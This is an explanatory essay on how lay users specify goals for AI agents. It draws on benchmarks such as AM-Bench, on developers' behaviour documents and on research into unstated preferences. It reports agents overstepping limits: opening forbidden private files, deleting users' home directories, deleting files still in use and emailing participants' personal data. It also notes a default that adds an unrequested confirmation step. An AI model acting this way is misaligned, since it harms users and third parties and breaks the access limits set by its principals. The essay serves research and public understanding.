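# Can the General Public Say What It Wants from AI? Lay Requests, Public Understanding and the Specification of AI Goals

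## From what a person wants to what a machine is told

Specifying the goals of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means telling it what to bring about and what to leave alone. For most of the history of computing, programmers did this by writing out every step in a formal language. People now instruct AI systems in ordinary English or Hindi, and most of them are lay users, with no training in AI, programming or writing instructions for machines. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive systems, describes a move from procedures to outcomes, in which users increasingly state the result they want and the system works out how to achieve it. Users no longer need to know how to do a task, but they still have to say what would count as having done it. The public as a whole faces a larger version of the same job, because someone must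 also decide how these systems should behave towards everyone.

### Models, prompts and agents

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to respond to text with more text. It is the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A prompt is the text a person gives the model to get something done. On its own, a language model can only write. When connected to tools, which are other programs that search the web, read a calendar or move a file, it becomes an AI agent that can take many steps and change things in the world. The harness is the software around the model that gives it context and tools and runs its steps.

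OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, describes the loop in which an agent works. The model receives the prompt and a list of available tools, then writes a call to one of them, such as a search for unread messages. The harness runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message that ends its turn. A careless tool call may do more damage than a careless chat answer that the reader notices, because it may send an email or erase a file. OpenAI tells its models to take extra care with such steps because they are hard or impossible to reverse.

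A model that has only learned to continue text is a poor assistant. It may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers therefore train it further on example requests with good responses and on people's judgments about which of two responses is better. Real requests rarely say everything, so a response that people rate highly has usually supplied something the writer left out. This training therefore teaches the model to guess what the writer meant. In *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) add that such models tend to return work that looks finished however vague the prompt, even when the user has not yet worked out what to ask for.

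### Goal, context and constraint

Suppose a school secretary has an AI agent with access to her email, and on a Friday she types "clear up my inbox before Monday". Her intention is what she wants to happen, whether or not she has put it into words. Her request is what she typed. A specification would describe the task precisely enough to tell an acceptable result from an unacceptable one, and her request falls far short of that. An empty inbox would satisfy it, and so would a full one with every message in a labelled folder. "Before Monday" could be a deadline, or it could refer to the messages that arrived before Monday. The request is underspecified, meaning that several different results would satisfy it but she would accept only some of them.

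*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents cope with incomplete instructions, divides a full specification into a goal, a context and constraints. If someone pressed the secretary, she might fill in the parts like this.

| Part | What it covers | What the secretary would add |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The final state, and what must be in place for the task to count as complete | By Monday at eight the inbox holds only messages that still need a reply, because a colleague is covering for her that week |
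| Context | The facts an agent needs to get there: which things, which sources, which tools | The school account, not the private one; anything from a parent or the county office matters, even if it looks automatic |
| Constraint | What the agent may do and open, what needs approval, what must survive | Delete nothing for good; send nothing in her name; stay out of the folder with pupils' health records |

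Huang and colleagues distinguish two ways each part can go wrong. It may be ambiguous, as "clear up" is, or missing, as all of the secretary's constraints are. She also leaves out her reason for asking, though a good result depends on it. An inbox that a stranger can take over on Monday is different from one that only looks tidy to its owner.

Constraints need separate treatment because an agent can complete a task while violating them. Huang and colleagues score completion and compliance separately and count a run as a success only if it passes both. They apply all the constraints even in versions of a task whose instructions never mention them. If an agent deletes the secretary's messages, she loses them whether she forbade deletion or forgot to, although it may seem unfair to fault a machine for breaking a rule that nobody stated.

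Ram and colleagues distinguish three kinds of detail that a request can leave out: those where any reasonable choice will do, those where the user has a definite answer but has not given it, and those where the user has no answer yet but would form one when faced with the alternatives. The secretary does not care what the archive folder is called. She knows that the health records are off limits but did not think to write it down. She has no view on the three newsletters she half reads until somebody shows her the list, and then she finds that she would like to keep one.

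### Wishes taken at their word

A literal executor is a machine that treats the request as the whole specification and accepts any result that fits the words. Deleting every message is the quickest way to fit the secretary's words. OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists a nearly identical case among its risks, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this worry long before chatbots. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) recalls the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Jo and colleagues take the name of their "Fantasia problem" from Disney's film of the story. Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning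 that production should have stopped six months earlier. This kind of disaster requires both that people have told the machine their purpose incompletely and that the machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to step in. In that situation, Wiener wrote, people had better be quite sure that they have put in the purpose they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it". An agent that works through a weekend while its user is away from her desk comes close to meeting the second condition, even if each of its steps is trivial.

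Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), an essay much cited by people who work on AI risk, made the first condition look harder to escape than Wiener had. It describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building with his mother inside. The device does not understand English, so he gives it her photograph and asks for the greatest possible distance between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each added restriction rules out one kind of disaster and leaves the others possible. Yudkowsky argues that the wish sounded safe because people do not consider plans they would find abhorrent, so they do not think to rule them out. The secretary's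 missing constraints look like a mild case of the same problem.

Yudkowsky concluded that no wish smaller than a whole human morality is safe, and that a genie is safe only if it already shares the wisher's standards. In a May 2024 note, he objected to readers who took the essay as a prediction that AI would fail to understand human values. He wrote that the argument concerns how complex those values are, and therefore how much a machine would have to want, not how much it could predict or understand. The distinction matters for reading the essay today because current models differ from the pump most in their understanding.

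### Why today's models are not brooms

The Outcome Pump has almost unlimited power and no knowledge of people, whereas an agent with access to one mail account has limited power and a great deal of knowledge about people. Its training text includes many examples of people tidying inboxes and losing messages they needed, and its instruction training rewarded responses that fitted what users meant. Developers also write down how they want models to interpret requests. In *Claude's Constitution*, a document that the company Anthropic uses to train its Claude models and that describes how it wants them to behave, Askell and Carlsmith ask for requests to be interpreted "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several options, and someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want new arguments.

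Askell and Carlsmith also include standards that users might not mention even if asked to spell out their aims, such as staying in the programming language they are already using. The secretary's table lists only what she would say if questioned. OpenAI similarly instructs its models to attend to the letter and the spirit of a request and to assume that the user wants roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. When a user leaves the goal unclear, it tells agents to lean towards caution and limit the harm from irreversible mistakes.

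But a guess based on the average person is less reliable the more the user differs from that average. A model can infer that the secretary does not want her mail destroyed, since hardly anybody would, but it cannot infer from general knowledge that a colleague takes over on Monday. An agent that read her recent messages first might find the handover note. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or intent. A machine can therefore restore common constraints more easily than facts particular to one person's life.

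Some damage comes from errors in carrying out a task. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, one OpenAI model wiped users' entire home directories in a handful of cases because it mishandled a setting for temporary files. A better-worded request would probably not have prevented this.

### Who else sets the goal

When the secretary presses enter, the model receives her words along with instructions from people she has never met. The most important come from the developer's behaviour document, such as the *Model Spec* or *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how its models should act towards everyone. OpenAI ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Rules that no one can override in a conversation rank highest, followed by OpenAI's other rules, instructions from businesses that build products on the model, and then the user's own instructions.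 Guidelines on matters such as tone rank last, and even a hint can override them. Anthropic, which published its constitution in January 2026, ranks itself first, then the businesses, then end users. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, treats that ordering as the constitution of a privately governed polity. Both schemes give the lay user wide freedom within limits set by others.

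Behaviour documents also set defaults, meaning what a system does when the request does not specify. In a *Model Spec* example similar to the secretary's case, a user asks the assistant to clean up an email account by unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting promotional messages from the last six months. OpenAI wants the assistant to offer a list before it unsubscribes from anything, and to suggest archiving the messages instead of deleting them. For a user like the secretary, this default restores a constraint she forgot. But the user in the example explicitly asked for deletion and still gets a question back, so the default adds a step for people who did say what they meant.

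OpenAI rejects the simpler option of telling a capable model to be helpful and safe and leaving the rest to its judgment. It argues that intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs between values to make, and that so short a rule would leave the public nothing definite to argue about. However, a written rule does not guarantee the behaviour. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o complied with the *Model Spec* 72% of the time and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. OpenAI also revises the rules, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record another revision that August.

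The law takes precedence over both the request and the behaviour document. It applies to developers and users directly, and to the model through the document, since OpenAI's top-level rules require models to avoid breaking the law whatever a user asks. If the school must by law keep certain correspondence for some years, it must do so regardless of the secretary's wish for a clean inbox or a company's default.

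Lay people can influence each of these levels. As users, they write requests. They can help shape behaviour documents by taking part in surveys and citizens' assemblies, and OpenAI has run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. As buyers, they can choose one company's product over another's, and as voters, they can press for laws. These roles require different abilities, since a user needs to describe only one inbox but a voter needs some idea of what agents do in millions of them.

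Whether the public can say what it wants from AI is therefore four questions, and a person may be able to do one of these things but not another. The first is whether people can form the want at all, since the secretary has no view on her newsletters until she sees them. The second is whether they can put it into words, including the constraints so obvious that they never come to mind. The third is whether they can recognise when it has been fulfilled. On Monday morning, a tidy inbox looks the same whether or not the agent was right to archive a parent's letter. The fourth is whether they can demand it of others. The secretary's messages also sit in other people's inboxes, which may be tidied by agents she does not instruct, from companies she did not choose.

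## What requests leave out, and what it costs

People can go wrong in several ways when they put a want into words, and each needs a different fix. The school secretary's request was underspecified because she would accept only some of the results that fit both her words and whatever else her agent can look up. A request is well specified, however short, if the person would accept all such results, and mistaken if they would accept none.

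A request can be clear and still be mistaken. Suppose the secretary's colleague Anna Bergman is covering for her, but the secretary tells the agent to forward the week's mail to Anna Berg. The address book lists only one Anna Berg, so the request is unambiguous and omits nothing, yet an agent that follows it sends parents' letters to the wrong person. Asking the secretary to be more precise would not help. The agent can catch the error only if something else it can see, such as a handover note, contradicts the request.

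*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which a request is underspecified whenever its wording and the available context do not determine a single intended sequence of actions. It is useful to include context, since the same words can be complete for an agent that has read the handover note and incomplete for one that has not. But requiring a single sequence is too strict, because the name of the archive folder would count as a gap even though the secretary would accept any sensible name. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) count only omissions of essential requirements that leave "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors" open, which is closer to what a user would complain about.

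One task in AM-Bench, the test by Huang and colleagues, shows how an ambiguous request differs from one with information missing. The full request is for the number of lines in a file, as a single integer. The ambiguous version is for "a suitable summary" of the file. The version with the goal missing gives the file's location and a list of things to leave alone, but no desired result. A careful reader can ask what "suitable" means, but when information is missing, there is no unclear word to ask about. A missing constraint is even harder to notice, because the rest of the request seems complete.

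### Forty-eight tasks with pieces removed

Huang and colleagues built AM-Bench to measure how each kind of gap affects agents' performance. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and finding a meeting time across time zones, and wrote a full version of each that stated its goal, context and constraints. They then made six degraded versions of each task by making one of those three parts ambiguous or removing it. Five models (two from DeepSeek, two variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and GLM-5.3) attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Each run was limited to five minutes, and agents got no reply if they asked a question.

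Huang and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the agent completed the task and complied with every constraint, stated or not. They checked the output and the required steps for completion, and the log of the agent's actions for compliance. The last column below is an estimate, explained later, of how often the agents would have succeeded if someone had answered their questions. All figures are percentages of runs.

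| Version of the request | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Agent asked a question | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
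| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, an unclear goal cut completion by 57.2 percentage points but barely affected compliance. When the goal was missing, 80% of runs ended with the work unfinished and no rule broken. Unclear context also left most of the work undone, and it increased token use the most. Agents processed about 66,600 more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run than with the full request, probably because they searched through candidate files to find the right one.

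Unclear constraints had almost the opposite effect, lowering completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. When the constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more often than with full instructions, but every finished run had broken at least one constraint.

In each degraded version, success fell on at least 45 of the 48 tasks. Results also became less repeatable. With full instructions, 85% of the combinations of task, model and harness succeeded at least once in three tries, and 67% succeeded every time. With an ambiguous goal, the figures were 39.7% and 10.8%. A user who gets one good result from such a request has therefore learned little about what the same words will produce next time.

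The 73-point fall probably overstates the effect of omission alone, because in the scheduling task both incomplete versions of the request also encourage the agent to open forbidden files. The full request forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these expose private data and are not needed. The version with missing constraints drops the prohibition and the warnings, and it also tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that seems useful. A conscientious human assistant might well open the packet after reading that. The ambiguous version keeps a ban on clearly secret material, but its tool descriptions present the forbidden files as part of submitting the work.

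The nudge is unlikely to explain everything. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 69 families of tasks based on incidents in running software services. It varies the clarity of the instruction while keeping the environment and the safe action fixed. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target ambiguous. Cues about how far the damage could spread had only a weak effect on their behavior, whereas a cautious person would slow down as the stakes rose.

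### Damage behind a finished job

A user can usually see that a goal was unclear, because the agent returns the wrong thing or nothing at all. She then rephrases and tries again, which takes time. A broken constraint is harder to notice because it may leave no mark on the result. In one AM-Bench task, the agent writes a report from a web server's access logs. One of the DeepSeek models produced twelve byte-for-byte identical reports across two harnesses and two versions of the request. In five of those runs the agent had broken the rules on what it could open, but anyone judging only the reports would have passed all twelve.

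Only the record of the agent's actions shows the difference, and a lay user is unlikely to read it or to know which entries matter. The harm may also fall on someone else. If the secretary's agent opens pupils' health records while tidying her inbox, she still gets a tidy inbox, and the families do not know that the agent read their records. This failure starts with the request itself, because she did not think of the constraint when she wrote and so has no reason to check afterwards whether the agent respected it.

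An agent could discover missing information in time by asking a question. Huang and colleagues estimated how much their agents' questions would have helped. Whenever an agent asked for information or permission, they replaced that run's outcome with the average outcome of the same model and harness on the version of the task with full instructions. All other runs kept their real outcomes. The estimate for each run is (1 − C)J + CF, where C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 otherwise, J is the run's actual success, and F is the average success with full instructions.

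By this estimate, answers to the agents' questions would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when a constraint was missing. An answer would have turned about 65% of the missing-constraint runs that included a question into successes, but the agents asked one in only 4.9% of runs. An agent that lacks a constraint can finish the job without meeting anything that prompts it to stop, whereas one that lacks a goal soon gets stuck.

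The estimate is generous because it assumes that the user's answer supplies everything the request left out, and it does not count any breach that came before the question. It is still not an upper bound, because it includes only gains from questions these agents asked. How often they asked depended heavily on the harness, which most users never think about. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of degraded runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. For the larger DeepSeek model, the estimated gain from answers was 27.2 points in NullClaw and 0.4 points in OpenClaw.

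### What models fill in unasked

Many gaps do no harm because the model fills them as the user would have wished. To measure how often this happens, Yang and colleagues collected twenty requirements for each of three jobs: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining computer code. Some came from published prompts, some from a language model asked to imagine failures, and some from errors in real outputs. Yang and colleagues kept a requirement if at least one of three human annotators thought it important. They then wrote prompts that each stated ten of a job's requirements, and checked the outputs against all twenty.

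The study found that models infer 41.1% of unstated requirements, counting a requirement as inferred only if the outputs met it at least 98% of the time. On average, models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when it was left out. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well do better.

Which unstated requirements models infer probably matters more than how many they infer overall. Models inferred 70.7% of those about format, such as opening with a short summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply in some situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. On health advice and lesson planning, two further tasks closer to what lay people bring to a chatbot, models inferred 25.1% of unstated requirements overall.

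People who write prompts do not seem to know which requirements models need to be told. Models would have met 65.2% of the requirements in the published prompts without being told. Only 14.3% were conditional, the kind that models miss most often.

Models also meet unstated requirements less consistently than stated ones. When a developer replaced one version of a model with the next, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Outputs from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for instance, were 48% less likely to be easy to skim than those from the May version. When the rest of the prompt changed slightly, compliance varied more than twice as much for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

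Yang and colleagues think all this matters less to ordinary users than to developers, because a user's prompt is usually a one-off that succeeds if a single answer is satisfactory. That seems right for a chat but is less convincing for a standing instruction. If the secretary has an agent tidy her inbox every Friday, she relies on the same unstated defaults each time, and an update can change them without her asking.

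She would also have to read many outputs to discover the change. Yang and colleagues give a formula for how many outputs a person must inspect to find a missing requirement. The number depends on the chance that any one output reveals the problem, which is the product of three probabilities: that the requirement applies, that the output violates it, and that the reader notices. If a requirement applies to one case in five, the model violates it in half of those cases, and she notices every violation, each output has a 10% chance of revealing the problem. She must then read about 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding it. If she notices only half the violations, she must read about twice as many.

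### Why not write everything down

Longer requests, the obvious remedy, helped less than one might expect in tests by Yang and colleagues. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt listed nineteen, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3.

Part of the loss came from limits in the models. Models followed some requirements less well in a long list, even when nothing else in the list obviously conflicted with them. GPT-4o, for example, largely stopped using analogies and examples when given eighteen other requirements. This weakness should shrink as models get better at following instructions. A program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state raised the average score by 3.8% and cut the length of the prompts by more than 40%, largely because it dropped requirements the model met anyway.

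The rest of the loss came from conflicts between requirements, which better models will not remove. Yang and colleagues counted a pair as conflicting if stating one requirement lowered the rate at which models met the other by more than five points. That was true of 11.4% of pairs, or about twenty of the 190 pairs in a list of twenty requirements. When a prompt asked for a code explanation that a beginner could follow, models became much less likely to describe how the code handles errors or which libraries it depends on. The rate at which models met one such requirement fell by 41.1 points.

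Each of those requirements is reasonable alone, but they conflict because they compete for the same limited space or serve different readers. The same list asked for an explanation of at most 500 words that also covered side effects, edge cases, dependencies and possible applications. People who want all of these things also have some sense of which matter most, but they rarely include that in a list of requirements.

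The secretary's wishes also conflict. She wants the inbox to hold only messages that need a reply, and she wants her colleague to see anything from a parent. An automatic notice that a child will be absent on Tuesday comes from a parent and needs no reply. An agent given both rules would not know what to do with it. She would have to decide which rule matters more, and she may not have thought about that before the notice arrived.

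### How small errors add up

Suppose a request leaves five requirements unstated, and the agent has a 90% chance of guessing each one correctly. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the agent disappoints the user in about two requests out of five. With ten unstated requirements, the chance falls to 35%. To get everything right in 90% of requests in the five-requirement case, the agent would have to guess each requirement correctly about 98% of the time.

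Real guesses are seldom independent. If an agent has to get five guesses right, and each is right 90% of the time, it will satisfy the user between 50% and 90% of the time. The figure is 90% if all the errors fall on the same requests and 50% if no two errors fall on the same request.

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave agents 205 short requests on a simulated iPhone, each with requirements that a user would expect to be met without stating them. For example, a user who asks an agent to "Delete old documents to free up space" would not expect it to delete files that are still in use or have no backup. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first in *Implicit intelligence* (2026), the online ranking by Labelbox, where both researchers work. On average it met 75.3% of the criteria for a request, and it met all of them in 53.2% of requests.

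The model met three quarters of the criteria but still disappointed the user almost half the time. Most requests had three to five criteria, and if success on each had been independent, the model would have met all of them in only 24% to 43% of requests. Its errors therefore clustered, partly because some requests were harder than others.

### Will better models guess right?

Some of these problems may be temporary, because a good enough model could work out what people mean. On Labelbox's ranking, GPT-4.1 passed 18.5% of the requests and Claude Opus 4.6 nearly three times as many. Tools can also supply some of the missing context. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* describes one that infers what programmers left out of short requests and adds it before the model starts work. It improved the correctness of the resulting edits by 27%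 with no further input from the programmers.

Progress has been uneven, though. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of Labelbox's requests, while the later GPT-5.4 passed only 27.3%. Extra reasoning time helped some models and hurt others. Of the five models in AM-Bench, the two GPT-5.6 variants succeeded most often with full instructions and least often, on average, with degraded ones. Being good at clear tasks does not seem to automatically make a model good at unclear ones. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a request only if at least one leading model failed it, which lowers the pass rates by design, and stronger models have come out since the ranking, so these scores do not show the limit of what models can do.

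A model can more easily guess what a request leaves out when nearly everyone would want the same thing. Hardly any student wants to email a teacher the names and birth dates of an experiment's participants, yet GPT-5 did this in one of Labelbox's examples when it attached files without reading them. Nearly every traveller would want to hear about a visa requirement. Most of the conditional requirements that Yang and colleagues' models often missed are also ones that nearly everyone shares, so there is good reason to expect improvement.

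Other information is specific to one person but recorded somewhere. In another Labelbox example, a user asks an agent to delete old interview recordings. Four are past the retention date, but two of those are attached to unfinished reminders. Gemini 3 Flash, which ranks well below the leaders, checked the reminders and kept the two files. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 went by the date alone and deleted all four. All three models could have checked the reminders, but looking for such information takes time and requires access, which many constraints restrict. An agent that searches every folder to learn what the secretary wants will eventually open the health records.

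The remaining information is specific to each person and recorded nowhere, so a better model doesn't help. Suppose nine people in ten want their newsletters archived, the tenth wants them left alone, and nothing in the request or the files tells them apart. The best guess is to archive, and it will be wrong for one person in ten however capable the model is. The arithmetic of the five guesses therefore applies even to a perfect model. If five such preferences are independent, only 59% of people hold the majority view on all of them, and a model that always guesses what most people want will get something wrong for the other 41%.

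Tests like the one by Sirdeshmukh and Wetter cannot measure this part of the problem. Two reviewers checked that each request's hidden requirements reflected shared expectations and that the agent could discover the relevant facts. This makes the test fair, but it also excludes requirements peculiar to one user. Suppose the head teacher asked the secretary in the corridor to keep one family's complaint away from the rest of the office. The agent will respect that request only if the secretary mentions it, because no file contains it and no general knowledge about schools implies it.

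## Why people leave things unsaid

The school secretary knew about the family's complaint and could have mentioned it to her agent in one sentence. People leave details out of requests for at least four reasons. One way to tell the reasons apart is to imagine what she would do if someone asked her about the missing detail.

| Why she left it out | Example | What she would do if asked |
|---|---|---|
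| She has not formed the want yet | Which of three half-read newsletters to keep | Look at them first, then decide |
| She has the want but cannot put it into words | Which parents' messages are urgent | Sort a sample correctly, but fail to state a rule |
| Saying it seemed more trouble than it was worth | A colleague takes over on Monday | Answer at once |
| She would rather not say it | The inbox holds a complaint about her own mistake, and she would not mind losing it | Avoid a direct answer |

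One request can contain all four kinds of gap. A clarifying question reliably fills only the gaps people leave to save effort, because in those cases they already have an answer and do not mind giving it.

### Wants that form along the way

*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes a view, based on two decades of research on decisions, that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them. The usual view in economics is instead that people have preferences before anyone asks, and that a good question reveals them.

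The main evidence is a pattern called preference reversal, in which two ways of asking that ought to produce the same ranking produce opposite ones. In the classic case, people choose between a bet with a good chance of a small prize and a bet with a small chance of a large one. Many choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked to price both. It is hard to say which ranking is the real one, and Slovic asks in what sense such preferences exist at all.

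The same could easily happen with the secretary's newsletters. She may name only one however the agent asks, and she would then lose the other two if it asked which to keep, but keep them if it asked which to delete.

### The Fantasia argument

In their April 2026 paper on the "Fantasia problem", Jo and colleagues argue that today's assistants handle unformed wants badly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

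1. People usually start a complex task with an abstract goal and make it concrete by working on the task.
2. They often turn to an AI assistant while the goal is still abstract, but they phrase the prompt as an instruction.
3. The assistant treats the prompt as a complete statement of what they want and returns finished work, so it makes decisions they have not yet reached.
4. Making those decisions is how they would have formed the goal.
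5. Developers should therefore train models to judge which decisions to take and which to leave to the user, as well as to infer what the user wants.

Research on creative tasks supports the claim that people form goals as they work. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) describes an early study of artists drawing still lifes. Those who handled and rearranged the objects produced drawings that experts judged more original, although these artists may simply have been more skilled.

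Jo and colleagues give several reasons why people still ask too early. People prefer quick results to slow planning, and they may overestimate how much a fluent model can infer. The products also contribute, because a single text box encourages one-shot requests and a subscription makes every further prompt feel free.

The paper names three failures that can follow. Premature execution means carrying out a request before the user has worked out what they want, as when someone unsure of their argument asks for an essay draft and gets a polished essay. False satisfaction means the result pleases the user now but works against their longer-term goals. For example, a student may be happy to receive a solved problem set but then be unprepared for the exam. Anchoring means an early output limits what the user considers next, even when other options would be better.

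Jo and colleagues also propose a measure for each failure. For premature execution, they add up e(1 − c)B over the turns of a conversation, where e is how firmly the model commits to one way of doing the task, c is how clear the user is about the goal, and B is how much revision follows. A finished draft therefore adds nothing to the score if the user was already clear, or if the user accepts it without changes, though the second case may be the worst. Their measure of false satisfaction could detect that case, since it compares the user's satisfaction at the end of the conversation with their satisfaction some time later, but such follow-up data are rare. They would measure anchoring by how closely the final result resembles the model's early outputs, but that score would also be high if the model had guessed right.

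The paper argues for a position and does not establish how often any of this happens. In its own tests, the researchers wrote the prompts and judged the outputs themselves. Its weakest claim is probably that finished work keeps people from fully forming a goal, because people also discover what they want by reacting to something finished.

### Who sets the goals in joint work

Records of real conversations suggest that both things happen. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 638 conversations in which people used chatbots for programming, data analysis, writing or planning. A language model broke each conversation into goals and checkable requirements, then traced who had introduced or influenced each one. The model was more than 90% accurate in manual checks.

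Users did 75–89% of the goal-shaping, but the models' share grew as the goals became more specific. In a comparison of chatbots and autonomous agents, chatbots contributed 33% of the requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis, while agents contributed 5% to 18%. The agents' figures may understate their role, because the method traces requirements that appear in the conversation, and an agent can settle a detail by acting without mentioning it.

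Kim and colleagues also sorted a small sample of requirements by hand. Of the requirements that users introduced under the assistant's indirect influence, 60% were new demands made in response to something the assistant had produced. A draft can therefore help users decide what they want, provided they still see it as open to change.

When users are vague, the model makes more of the decisions. In simulations where language models played both user and assistant, the assistant's share of requirements rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user gave only loose directions. Results did not improve, since the number of requirements in a session had almost no correlation with output quality.

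People do not seem to notice how many decisions they leave to AI. When ten regular AI users planned a trip with a model and then saw an analysis of the conversation, nine noticed things they had missed. One agreed with the final plan but added, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". People who use AI less often might notice even less, but the study included only regular users.

Ram and colleagues reviewed 198 AI systems built for open-ended work such as writing and design, where users should be especially likely not to have worked out what they want. The most common pattern was to translate an outcome the user had stated into settings or steps. They conclude that designers usually ask how a user should express an outcome, not whether the user has worked out what it is. Almost none of the systems distinguished a tentative wish from a firm decision.

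Many of the systems do show undecided users some options to choose from, but the options then help determine what those users want. As Ram and colleagues put it, "a different candidate set would have produced a different intent". They also warn that, after many rounds of suggestions, users may mistake the system's ideas for their own.

### Knowing more than one can say

The secretary's sense of which messages are urgent is different, because she would sort the same pile in much the same way this week and next. She has a stable standard but can't put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and Ram and colleagues quote his summary of it: "we can know more than we can tell".

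Practice can make the problem worse. Subramonyam and colleagues give the example of explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one. Someone making the sandwich is reminded to mention opening the jar because they have to open it, but someone only writing instructions gets no such reminder. Similarly, if the secretary tidied the inbox herself, she would remember that the health records were off limits as soon as she came to the folder. She doesn't get that reminder when she delegates the job.

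Subramonyam and colleagues treat this difficulty as part of the "gulf of envisioning", the distance between a person's initial intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it. The term extends design researcher Donald Norman's "gulf of execution", the gap between what users intend and the actions a program offers them. Menus and buttons help users across that gap by showing what is possible. A chatbot accepts any sentence, so users don't need to find the right button, but they have to imagine the task, the instructions and the result for themselves.

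In *Envisioning*, Subramonyam and Seifert (2025) name three gaps within the gulf. The intentionality gap is not knowing what the task should be, the instruction gap is not knowing how to explain it, and the capability gap is not knowing what to expect from the model. The gulf therefore covers unformed wants, tacit wants and ignorance of the model, which need different remedies. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a core design challenge, and argues that narrowing it will take both interfaces that make models easier to guide and models that understand users better.

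Even when people can describe what they want, they often choose different words from one another. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words people spontaneously chose for things in five areas of computing. In every area, the chance that two people favoured the same word was below 20%. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, puts this chance at 7% to 18% for commands, and notes that someone who wants to remove a file might try "delete", "erase", "kill" or "trash".

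Programmers tried to solve this by accepting synonyms. With twenty synonyms for a command, the chance of a match rose to about 80%, but the same word could then refer to different commands. In a program with only 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command 15% of the time.

Language models have largely solved the problem of synonyms, such as "trash" and "erase" for "delete", but they still have to work out which of several things one word means, as with the secretary's "clear up". People do this partly by drawing on shared history. In experiments that Brennan describes, pairs of people identified pictures for each other and settled on descriptions such as "the rainbow fish". They often kept using these descriptions even when "fish" would have been enough, and were more likely to switch to the simpler word with a new partner. Similarly, "the usual Friday tidy" could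 be a complete request to a colleague who has done it before, but a new agent would learn almost nothing from it.

### When saying it is not worth the effort

People leave some details unsaid because typing them is a nuisance. Subramonyam and colleagues use the prompt "Write a toast for Taylor". The user knows that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring, that the speech should last about five minutes and that it should mention golf. But a generic toast may be good enough that typing all this isn't worth the effort.

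Leaving things out can be sensible. Suppose a detail takes twenty seconds to type, the model would get it wrong one time in ten without being told, and each mistake takes two minutes to fix. Typing the detail saves only twelve seconds of fixing on average, so the user does better to leave it out. The same habit is riskier when an agent can do something irreversible, because a mistake then does far more harm than losing two minutes.

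The calculation also assumes that users know how often the model will guess wrong and will notice when it does. Neither assumption is safe. Yang and colleagues found that even people who write prompts carefully often state requirements the model would have met anyway.

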